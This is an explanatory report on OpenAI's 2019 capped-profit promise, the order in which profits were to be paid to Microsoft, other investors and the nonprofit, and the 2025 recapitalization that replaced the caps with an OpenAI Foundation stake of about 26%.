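# OpenAI's capped-profit promise and the OpenAI Foundation's stake

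## OpenAI's nonprofit, its company and the terms needed to follow the money

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a company that the charity controls. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded the charity in December 2015 under the legal name OpenAI, Inc., and for the next ten years most people called it the nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit set up the company, at first a partnership named OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. OpenAI said then that investors and employees could earn only up to a ceiling, and that everything above the ceiling would belong to the nonprofit. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI abolished the ceilings. The company became OpenAI Group PBC, with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of those shares and a right to receive more.

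Judging whether the public got more or less from that exchange than OpenAI had pledged requires a few legal and financial ideas, most of them simple.

### A charity that needed investors

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company whose aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Altman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. In its application for charity status, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and did not intend to play any role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The agency approved the application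 in November 2016.

The nonprofit received far less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later said that the nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud providers also gave credits and discounts on computing, worth $1.8 million from Amazon and $50 million or more each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

OpenAI's researchers at first thought that progress came mainly from the ideas of very good scientists and that supercomputers mattered less. They learned from experience that the most capable systems also used the most computing power. OpenAI recalls estimating in 2019 that it would need to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That is some seventy times the cash it had collected from donors. The exact figure deserves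 some caution because OpenAI wrote this history while arguing for a new structure. But the general scale does not look like hindsight, because in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) already described a need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers.

A charity cannot sell shares in itself or use them to attract recruits, as startups do. It can accept gifts, borrow, or charge for services, but a laboratory without a product had little hope of raising $10 billion in any of those ways. A charity can, however, own a business that sells stakes. OpenAI's was OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit owned the general partner, which ran the business, while investors and employees were limited partners, with a financial stake but no say in running it. The company started with around 100 employees, most of OpenAI's staff. In its first year it raised a little over $100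 million from early investors and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

### What a US charity is

Despite the name, a nonprofit charity may take in more than it spends, and it may pay salaries. But it may not distribute the surplus to owners, because it has no owners.

OpenAI's founding document, a certificate of incorporation dated 8 December 2015, is a typical example. A copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation exists exclusively for charitable or educational purposes, and specifically to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. It has no capital stock. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director or any private person. If the corporation closes, whatever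 remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

The public benefits from such a charity without owning any of it. A schoolteacher in Ohio, for example, has no certificate, vote or dividend from the OpenAI Foundation, and no share to sell. She does not choose the directors either, because under the bylaws in the same filing the sitting directors elect the board. The law protects her by restricting what other people may do with the property. Lawyers use the term *charitable trust* when the law requires a holder to use assets for a stated charitable purpose. A hospital that accepts $1 million for a cancer ward, for instance, may not build a car park with it. The schoolteacher usually cannot enforce such a restriction herself, and the job falls to a state attorney general.

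### Control, profits and the duty to spend

A charity with a company beneath it may control that company, may have a claim on its profits, and must spend what it has on its charitable purpose. People often treat the control, the claim and the duty as one thing when they speak of what "belongs" to OpenAI's nonprofit, but each can exist almost without the others.

Control is the power to run the company or to appoint and dismiss the people who do, and it need not match the size of anyone's investment. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain of entities as it stood in 2023. The nonprofit's board governed the partnership through the general partner, and through the same entity it managed a company one level down, in which Microsoft had a minority stake. The three law scholars inferred from a detail in the nonprofit's tax return that its ownership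 interest was 50% or less, though they could not find the exact figure. Control and ownership still do not match. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, though at the recapitalization it held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes nonprofit control as central to OpenAI's design, meant to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose. But legal control can be weak in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Almost all of the employees threatened to quit, and he was reinstated within days. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. They also noted that the protesting employees had a financial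 interest in the company, then worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion. Overlap between the two boards is another reason to look past the legal form. When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also to serve on the company's board.

A claim on a company's profits can be very valuable for a long time without yielding any money, because a company that puts all its earnings back into research has none to pay out. Until October 2025, the nonprofit was entitled to any profits above the caps on other people's returns. Since then it has been a shareholder like the others.

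The duty to spend applies to what the charity itself holds. The 2015 certificate sets the purpose of the spending but no timetable or yearly amount. US tax law imposes a minimum yearly payout on private foundations, which are typically funded by one family's or one company's endowment. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, and Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. A charity can control far more than it spends. In its tax return for 2024, a year in which investors valued the company at $157 billion, the nonprofit reported spending about $7.7 million on its charitable programs, nearly all of it on grants.

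Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote on the day of the recapitalization that the mission would advance through both the business and the Foundation (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). On that view, grants are only one way OpenAI serves its purpose, and a useful product counts as public benefit even if the charity receives no money from it.

### The financial terms

A *cap* is the most an investor or employee can ever receive from a stake. It is set either as a multiple of the sum invested or as a fixed amount. Someone who invests $10 million under a cap of 100 times can receive at most $1 billion.

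The *residual* is what remains for the nonprofit after the company has paid every capped claim in full. If the company has $5 billion to distribute and the capped claims total $3 billion, the residual is $2 billion. The contracts set an *order of payment*, called a waterfall in finance, which matters because the money may run out before everyone is paid. If the company had only $2.5 billion to distribute and the nonprofit were paid last, the residual would be zero.

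A *share* is a unit of ownership with no ceiling on its value. Someone who holds 26 of a company's 100 shares owns 26% of the company. The Foundation started with a 26% stake, which Taylor valued at about $130 billion. That implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. A *recapitalization* replaces one set of claims on a company with another. For instance, an investor might give up a right to at most $1 billion of profit in return for 2% of the shares. OpenAI's recapitalization replaced capped profit rights with ordinary shares.

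Figures such as $500 billion usually come from a sale of shares to investors. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines *post-money valuation* as the company's value before an investment plus the new funds. If investors agree that a company is worth $90 million and put in $10 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million and they own 10%. The valuation applies the price paid for a small part of the company to all of it. Nobody has offered to buy the rest at that price, and the company does not hold that amount in cash.

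*Dilution* is the fall in an owner's percentage when the company issues new shares to others. An owner of 26 shares out of 100 has 26%; after the company issues 30 more, the same 26 shares are 20% of 130. The owner's stake can still gain value. If the price per share doubles from $1 to $2, the 26 shares go from being worth $26 to $52. Percentages also depend on which shares are counted. Lawyers often use a "fully diluted" total, which treats every option and warrant as if its holder had already turned it into shares, but the 26% that OpenAI gives for the Foundation leaves out the Foundation's own warrant.

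A *warrant* is a right to receive or buy shares later on stated conditions. A warrant to buy 1,000 shares at $10 each earns its holder $15,000 if the shares are worth $25 each when the holder uses it, and nothing if they never rise above $10. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI (2025) named Anthropic, X.ai and the clothing maker Patagonia as other examples. Unlike a charity, which must keep any surplus for its purpose, a PBC may pay all its profit to its owners.

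### Main events

- **December 2015:** Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a charity in Delaware.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves the nonprofit's board.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, with capped returns for investors and employees.
- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman, who returns as chief executive days later.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI publishes a plan to turn the company into a PBC with ordinary shares.
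- **May 2025:** OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control of the company, a reversal of its earlier plan, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes the recapitalization, and the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation.
- **May 2026:** A federal court in Oakland dismisses Musk's claims against OpenAI as too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).
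- **December 2026:** The New York Times reports that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

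## What OpenAI promised about returns above the cap

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the promise on 11 March 2019, in the blog post that announced OpenAI LP. The nonprofit had already made more general commitments in its 2015 certificate of incorporation and its 2018 charter, neither of which mentions a cap or a sum of money. How free OpenAI was to change the caps later depends partly on whether its real commitment was the one in the blog post or the ones in the earlier documents.

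### The 2015 certificate and the 2018 Charter

OpenAI declared in the certificate that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", but the restriction that follows covers only the nonprofit's own income and assets. The certificate sets no limit on what investors may earn from a separate business beneath the nonprofit.

In 2015, OpenAI planned to share the technology itself. Under the certificate, the nonprofit would seek to release its technology as open source "when applicable", which gave it wide discretion. Altman went further that year, telling the journalist Steven Levy that because OpenAI was a nonprofit, it would be "freely owned by the world". Brian Merchant recounts the remark in a report for the AI Now Institute on the business models of AI companies.

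When the nonprofit registered with California in 2017, it said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Fortune (2026) found the same words in the nonprofit's tax filings for 2016 and 2017. "Evenly" is a much stronger standard than "widely". A free chatbot that a billion people can use spreads a benefit widely, but the distribution is far from even if a few thousand shareholders keep all the profit.

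OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in the spring of 2018. Jack Clark of OpenAI attached it to his testimony to Congress on 18 April that year, writing that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark, 2018). Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that would "unduly concentrate power". The word "evenly" does not appear in the Charter. OpenAI also writes there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, like the one a trustee owes to the beneficiaries of a trust.

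The Charter contains nothing about profits or payments. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and commits to minimizing conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

### What the 2019 announcement added

OpenAI's promise first extended to money when it created OpenAI LP. It wrote that any returns beyond the caps "are owned by the original OpenAI Nonprofit entity". This is stronger than a pledge to donate the excess, because under this wording the excess would never belong to the investors.

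OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies at least a hundredfold. If the capped claims totaled $10 billion, for instance, a hundred times that would be $1 trillion, and $990 billion of it would lie above the caps.

This was a forecast that depended on success. "Value" is also broader than "profit". In the same post, OpenAI said its goal was to ensure that most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", would benefit everyone. A new medicine or a cheap tutor would count toward that goal even if the nonprofit earned nothing from it.

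Altman explained why returns needed a limit in a public interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, shown in a video dated 18 May 2019. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". (In physics, a light cone includes everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach.) *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes the remark.

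On that reasoning, the caps protected against one extreme outcome and might have no effect if OpenAI merely became a very successful software company. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch reported a similar complaint, that the structure was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a limit of 10 or 20 times the investment might have served many of the same goals.

OpenAI had some reason to offer investors generous terms, because it had little else to show them. At the same event, according to Merchant, Altman said the company had never made any revenue and had no plans to. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them he meant it.

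The limit of 100 times applied to first-round investors. OpenAI wrote that it expected a lower multiple for later rounds "as we make further progress", but it did not commit to one or fix a figure. In an April 2023 talk, Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever explained that the earliest investors needed the largest possible reward to invest at all, and that the cap could fall as the company succeeded. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the 100-times round and that later investors would have "different" caps.

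### What was in the contracts

Part of the promise was also written into signed agreements. OpenAI negotiated a cap in advance with each investor or employee who took a stake. They all signed a statement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. The paperwork opened with a big purple box to this effect, which OpenAI reproduced in its post, along with a provision that left the nonprofit in control.

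The post was the only text OpenAI offered for its other statements. OpenAI cited no contract for the enormous returns it expected above the cap, the lower caps it expected in the future, or the goal that most of the value should benefit everyone.

The agreements limited what an investor could demand from the company. Members of the public would have had difficulty relying on them, since neither they nor anyone acting for them had signed, unless one counts the nonprofit. OpenAI's description of the agreements also did not rule out the company and an investor later agreeing to raise that investor's cap. On 12 March 2019, the day after the announcement, Alex Irpan, who works in machine learning, wrote in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that critics wondered how anyone could know that 100 times would not later become 1,000 times. Irpan himself was inclined to accept the new structure, which he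 thought was consistent with a sincere belief that AGI might come soon and would need a lot of money.

Altman described the caps in firmer terms to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In a passage that Hedley and colleagues quote, he testified that profit for investors and employees "is capped by binding legal commitments" and that the nonprofit "retains all residual value for the benefit of humanity". Nothing in that passage suggested that the arrangement was provisional.

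### Five questions about the promise

The 2019 text partly specifies what triggers the promised payment, how much is due and who receives it. It contains almost nothing about how the recipient must spend the money or who can enforce the promise.

A proposal from the end of the same year shows that some of that vagueness was avoidable. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies commit to donating a set part of any enormous profits, well before they had a serious prospect of earning them. The six authors worked at the University of Oxford, though the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, already gave an OpenAI email address. Their formula resembles an income tax, with rates that rise as a company's yearly profit grows relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when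 they assumed world output would be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within this range | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $488 billion for the year, or nearly a tenth of its profit.

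Under the Windfall Clause, a company owes money once its annual profit passes 0.1% of world output, $268 billion in the example. Anyone with the company's accounts could check this, and O'Keefe and colleagues put such transparency first among their criteria. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's share depended on payouts instead. Once an investor or employee had received the maximum, the nonprofit would own any further returns. But the company did not have to pay out anything at any profit level or by any date. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also wrote that it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received reduced payouts or none.

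OpenAI's promise was in one way far more generous than the Windfall Clause. OpenAI's nonprofit was to have 100% of the returns above the caps, while the clause's top rate is 50%. But OpenAI did not publish the level of returns at which the nonprofit's share would begin. It had set caps partner by partner, gave no figure for employees, and could bring in new investors, whose capped claims would raise that level further. Under the Windfall Clause, what a company owes does not depend on how much it has raised from investors.

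**Who receives returns above the cap.** OpenAI named one recipient, its own nonprofit. It promised no payment or share to any individual, and its announcement mentions "benefits everyone" only as a goal. O'Keefe and colleagues did not settle on a recipient, but wrote that people should be able to hold the "distributors" accountable and regard them as legitimate. They imagined some of the money reaching individuals, for example through a kind of "unemployability insurance" for a woman who lost her job to AI. They also considered the objection that governments should simply tax such profits, so that elected bodies decide how to spend them. They conceded that taxation might well be better overall, but argued that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. OpenAI's nonprofit could make the same case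 for itself, since its mission concerns all of humanity and no single government's does. But the objection still has some force, because nobody outside the nonprofit elects its directors.

The announcement contains almost nothing about how the nonprofit must spend returns above the cap. It mentions that the nonprofit ran educational programs, named Scholars and Fellows, and hosted policy initiatives. TechCrunch inferred that the excess would go to these activities, and reported that the nonprofit would distribute the money "as it sees fit". The activities would not have used much of $990 billion. Legally, the nonprofit had to spend the money within its charitable purpose. The 2015 certificate gives that purpose as funding AI technology, so a grant for more AI research fits it at least as well as help for people who lost their jobs to AI. An amended certificate of April 2020, which Hedley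 and colleagues cite, gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which allows almost any spending that someone could defend as broadly useful.

At the end of March 2023, The New York Times published a profile of Altman by Cade Metz, which Picciano (2023) excerpts at length in *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview*. Metz described Altman's "grand idea" as capturing much of the world's wealth through AGI and redistributing it to the people. Altman mentioned $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion as possible sums. He was still not sure how the company would distribute such wealth, but had once told Metz, "I feel like the A.G.I. can help with that." He had said something similar in 2019 about how investors would get their money, though the investors also had contracts that set out what they could receive.

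OpenAI wrote that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", without naming anyone who could hold it to that. The announcement also gives little indication of whether a court would enforce this commitment. The Windfall Clause is not much more helpful about enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would escape through loopholes or creative accounting, or simply break their word. They thought careful drafting could prevent some of this, but that the clause alone could not stop a company determined to flout it.

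OpenAI had put the nonprofit that would receive the money in charge of the company that would pay it. The Windfall Clause has no such arrangement. A company that signed the clause would still answer to shareholders, who would gain from every dollar it avoided donating. A nonprofit that controls the company paying it does not need to sue for its share if its directors want the money, but they can also use that control to give some of it up.

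### A commitment to the caps or to the mission

OpenAI's 2019 promise can be read either as a commitment to a specific arrangement, in which investors receive a fixed maximum and the nonprofit owns the rest, or as a commitment to its mission, with the caps as the means it had chosen for the time being.

OpenAI's own people often spoke as if capping returns were the main purpose of the structure. The announcement calls the capped return, with the excess going to the nonprofit, "the fundamental idea" of OpenAI LP. In the Stanford eCorner talk, Sutskever compared a stake in OpenAI to a bond, which ends once the borrower has repaid it. He said the company had a "finite obligation" to investors, where a normal company has an infinite one, and would become a nonprofit again after meeting it. Both descriptions depend on the caps. Hedley and colleagues, who include former OpenAI employees, count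 the caps among several limits OpenAI deliberately placed on itself because it foresaw that investors' interests might one day conflict with its purpose. They argued that removing the caps might amount to a massive transfer of wealth from humanity to shareholders. Even so, their letter puts the nonprofit's control of the company ahead of its financial claim.

OpenAI took the other view when defending its restructuring. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) described the mission as its unchanging "North Star" and wrote that it had "evolved its structure" to pursue that mission against competitors focused on private gain. The certificate and the Charter fit this account well, as both set out purposes and neither contains a cap.

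OpenAI's announcement also said that the arrangement could change. OpenAI hoped that "what we describe below" would work until its mission was complete, but "we may update our implementation as the world changes". What it described below included the section on caps and its sentence about excess returns going to the nonprofit. That section called the arrangement "an important first step". It is hard to argue that OpenAI hid the possibility of change, or that a careful reader in 2019 could have taken the cap of 100 times as permanent.

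There was also a financial reason to expect pressure for change, because a pledge to give up very large profits costs more as those profits become more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching windfall profits by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year. After discounting for the delay and the low probability, they put the pledge's cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave away in 2015. They wanted companies to sign early, while the pledge was still cheap. Similarly, an investor who agreed in 2019 to give up returns above 100 times the original investment gave up very little, but the same concession may be worth billions once the company has hundreds of millions of customers. If the people who made such a promise can revise it, they are therefore most likely to consider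 changing it around the time it becomes valuable.

The mission reading gives the public a weaker basis for holding OpenAI to its promise, especially as OpenAI has also rewritten its statements of purpose. Fortune traced a series of changes to the mission in OpenAI's tax filings, and according to index.vn, OpenAI's 2026 principles replace many of the Charter's "we commit" statements with suggestions for the whole industry.

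Still, OpenAI's freedom to update the implementation had limits. It had said the caps were meant to ensure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and a replacement can reasonably be held to that standard. If the nonprofit owned the returns above the caps, as OpenAI wrote, then loosening a cap took something from a charity and gave it to an investor. The nonprofit might have had good reason to agree, for example to raise money the mission needed, but a charity's property must serve its purposes, so it should have been able to show what the mission got in return.

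## How the capped return divided profits

The order of payment and the total size of the capped claims determined when the nonprofit would start to collect the residual. OpenAI's 2019 announcement did not include either. Most of what the public has since learned about them comes from documents that Fortune saw in January 2023 and from evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026.

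### A cap of 100 times, with one investor and then two

In an example TechCrunch used in 2019, someone who invested $10 million with returns capped at 100 times the investment could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything. Suppose this investor holds the only capped claim, and the company pays out $400 million in the first year, $600 million in the second and $200 million in the third. The investor receives all of the first two payments, which total $1 billion. The nonprofit receives the third payment and everything the company pays out after that.

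If a later investor puts in $100 million under a cap of six times, that investor can receive up to $600 million, and the capped claims now total $1.6 billion. If the two investors split each payment equally, the later investor reaches the cap once the company has paid out $1.2 billion, when the early investor is still owed $400 million. The contract must specify who then receives the later investor's half of each payment. The nonprofit starts collecting at $1.2 billion if it receives that half, but only after $1.6 billion if the early investor does. OpenAI's real arrangement raised the same question, with tens of billions of dollars at stake.

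### The documents from January 2023

In January 2023 Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in the company, on top of $3 billion it had already put in. Venture capital firms were meanwhile buying stakes from employees through a tender offer, an organized sale in which outsiders bid for existing holdings. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Inside the structure of OpenAI’s looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs*, described how OpenAI would divide its future profits once the deal closed. Two weeks later Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, added the later stages. Together they give this order:

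1. The "first close partners" recover the money they invested. Mathews and Kahn could not tell whether these were OpenAI's earliest backers, Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, or some later group.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share drops to 49%, which it keeps until it reaches $92 billion. The other investors and the employees also take 49%, until they reach about $150 billion.
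4. Once these claimants have reached their caps, their shares of the profits revert to the nonprofit.

The two shares in step 3 add up to 98%. The other 2% went to the nonprofit, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. So the nonprofit would have collected some money before the investors reached their caps, but only $2 of every $100.

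Mathews and Kahn first wrote that venture investors in the tender offer could earn at most $150 billion. In Kahn's later version, those investors share that limit with employees. This makes more sense because a tender offer moves existing stakes from employees to outsiders, and there is no obvious reason it would create a new claim on profits.

It is also unclear whether the $92 billion includes the $13 billion that Microsoft invested. Kahn calls it a profit, and The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) likewise counts the two sums separately, which would bring Microsoft's total to $105 billion. But under the caps in the lawyers' filing, Microsoft could receive 20 times its first $1 billion ($20 billion), six times the next $2 billion ($12 billion) and six times the last $10 billion ($60 billion). These add up to exactly $92 billion, so that figure probably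 includes the original investment.

The table below shows the payments in order on that basis, with the caps at their January 2023 level. It leaves out step 1, which would be only a little over $100 million if the first close partners were the 2019 investors. Kahn does not say who received the other 25% in step 2. The table is based on the assumptions that it went to the other investors and employees, and that they, not the nonprofit, take over Microsoft's share once Microsoft has been paid in full.

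| Total the company has paid out | Microsoft has received | Other investors and employees have received | The nonprofit has received | What changes at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17.3 billion | $13 billion | $4.3 billion | $0 | Microsoft's share falls from 75% to 49% |
| $178.6 billion | $92 billion | $83.3 billion | $3.2 billion | Microsoft reaches its cap |
| $246.6 billion | $92 billion | $150 billion | $4.6 billion | The others reach their cap |
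| $300 billion | $92 billion | $150 billion | $58 billion | Nothing; the nonprofit has been taking 100% |

In the last row, more than 90% of the nonprofit's money comes from the final $53 billion of payments. Even a company that paid out $240 billion over its lifetime would have left the nonprofit with less than $5 billion.

### Two ceilings and one residual

The $92 billion and $150 billion caps were separate, so money paid to Microsoft did not count toward the other group's cap, and Microsoft could reach its own cap years before the others did.

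It is less clear what would have happened to Microsoft's 49% in between. Kahn's wording, that the shares "revert" to the nonprofit if the caps are hit, could mean that each share reverts as soon as its holder reaches its cap. In that case, the nonprofit's part of each payment would have jumped from 2% to 51% when Microsoft reached its cap. By the time the company had paid out $246.6 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $38 billion instead of $4.6 billion.

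The other evidence favors the less generous reading. Musk's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would get 2%, at least until all outside investors had received their returns, which they put at $261 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that the residual came after every investor's capped claim (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Both were on Musk's side and had reason to make the nonprofit's position look poor. But a person familiar with the deal gave much the same account when it closed, telling Fortune (2023) that OpenAI would get back all profits beyond what it owed to investors and employees.

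The 2023 agreement called each capped claim a "target redemption amount". Schizer put their total at $275 billion, compared with $242 billion for Kahn's two ceilings combined. Part of the difference is a claim that belonged to the nonprofit itself, and part may be the claims of the 2019 investors, which would come to a little over $10 billion at 100 times their investment. On either total, the company had to pay out roughly $250 billion before the residual began.

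### The nonprofit's own capped claim

Besides the residual, the nonprofit had its own target redemption amount, like an investor's, in return for the intellectual property it had contributed. According to Schizer, the agreement valued that property at $60.8 million and gave the nonprofit a claim of $6.08 billion. That is 100 times the property's value, the same multiple that the first-round investors received. It is about 2.2% of $275 billion, which is consistent with the 2% in the lawyers' filing.

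Schizer compared this with Microsoft's $92 billion and asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. The nonprofit did very well relative to the recorded value of its contribution, since Microsoft's $13 billion could earn only about seven times its value. But the $60.8 million recorded for the nonprofit's contribution is questionable. It is less than half of the $137 million in cash that the nonprofit says it raised from donors, and it was the value assigned to the research the whole company was built on. If the contribution had been valued at $600 million, the same multiple would have given the nonprofit a claim of $60 billion, payable alongside the investors' claims instead of after them.

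Schizer's comparison also leaves out the residual, which was the nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps. The residual had no ceiling and was the larger part of what OpenAI had promised. Not For Private Gain summarizes the nonprofit's old position as about 2% of the equity plus the residual.

### How far off the residual was

When Microsoft signed in January 2023, OpenAI was far from having profits to distribute. It had projected spending of about $544.5 million for 2022, against revenue of just under $30 million, according to the documents Kahn saw. The technology news site GeekWire reported that revenue grew to more than $20 billion in 2025. Even if all of that had been profit and OpenAI had paid out the same amount every year, reaching $275 billion would have taken almost 14 years. Selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange could have settled the claims much sooner,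 and Schizer mentioned a listing as one such event.

Microsoft also had some power over when payouts were made. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, payouts to partners were among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners holding a majority of the money invested. Microsoft had put in 85% of that money, according to an internal OpenAI memo cited by GeekWire, so it had an effective veto. The nonprofit's directors without a stake could block a payout that favored investors too much, but they could not make one happen without Microsoft's consent.

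The order of payment covered only profits, which are what remains after a company has paid its suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier. Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on the trial lists three sources of income for Microsoft from the partnership: payments for its Azure cloud service, a share of profits and the return on its investment. The Azure payments were a cost to OpenAI, so Microsoft collected them before there was any profit to divide, and no cap applied to them.

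### A different cap for each investor

OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and the 100-times cap applied only to the small first round. The Microsoft figures in the next table come from the filing that Heath quotes.

| Investment | Amount | Cap | Most it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | A little over $100 million | 100 times | A little over $10 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
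| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected multiples to be lower in later rounds, and Microsoft's were. But the sums invested grew much faster than the multiples fell. Microsoft's 2023 investment had the lowest multiple in the table, yet it put six times as much money ahead of the residual as the whole first round did.

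The public did not know most of this at the time. According to the filing, Microsoft asked OpenAI to keep the 20-times figure out of the announcement, and OpenAI agreed. Microsoft's 2021 investment stayed private until 2023. The filing comes from an adversary, but Microsoft's own papers support its total. GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in court that a January 2023 memo to his board projected a $92 billion return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traced the same figure to Microsoft's planning documents.

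An earlier idea of the cap was far looser. In November 2018, according to the filing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella after a dinner with Altman that the new structure would offer returns "capped at $500B". Altman argued that if OpenAI ever returned that much, everything above it would go directly to the charity.

Much less is public about employees. They held profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of the company's profits up to a cap. The National Law Review says the 2025 conversion removed that cap. OpenAI gave no figure for employees' caps in 2019, and the $150 billion in Kahn's account covers employees and outside investors together. A multiple is also harder to apply to someone who contributed work and no cash, because it needs a starting value. In November 2023, when Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating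 officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion if Microsoft also paid Sutskever for his vested shares, according to a text exchange in Heath's collection. Those figures are prices for the stakes at the time and don't show how much the stakes could eventually have earned.

### Whether the caps limited anyone

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, did not think the cap would cost the company much. On 14 July 2019, the month Microsoft announced its first investment, she wrote to Nadella, Scott and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She seems to have been comparing the most Microsoft could earn with what most listed companies are worth. She was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but that was "Sam's call". Hood added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far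 more money from Azure than from any capped return.

Four months earlier, TechCrunch had suggested that a limit of 10 or 20 times might have been enough, and Microsoft's caps turned out to be at or below that. Hood was still unimpressed. A cap of 20 times takes nothing from an investor unless the investment becomes one of the most successful in history, and OpenAI had no product to sell in July 2019.

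OpenAI reached a valuation of $300 billion in 2025. If first-round investors bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, that valuation would bring them to the cap of 100 times. A $10 million investment would have bought a third of 1% of the company, and that stake would be worth $1 billion at the 2025 valuation.

The estimate assumes a starting valuation of $3 billion, which is a guess. If the starting valuation was $6 billion, the investor would not reach the cap until OpenAI was worth $600 billion. The estimate also leaves out dilution, although OpenAI issued many new stakes after 2019. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, the investor's percentage stake could have shrunk by up to 40% and still have reached the cap. Finally, the estimate treats the stake as an ordinary share. Nobody would have paid $1 billion for a right to receive at most $1 billion at some unknown date,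 so the figure is what the stake would have been worth without a cap.

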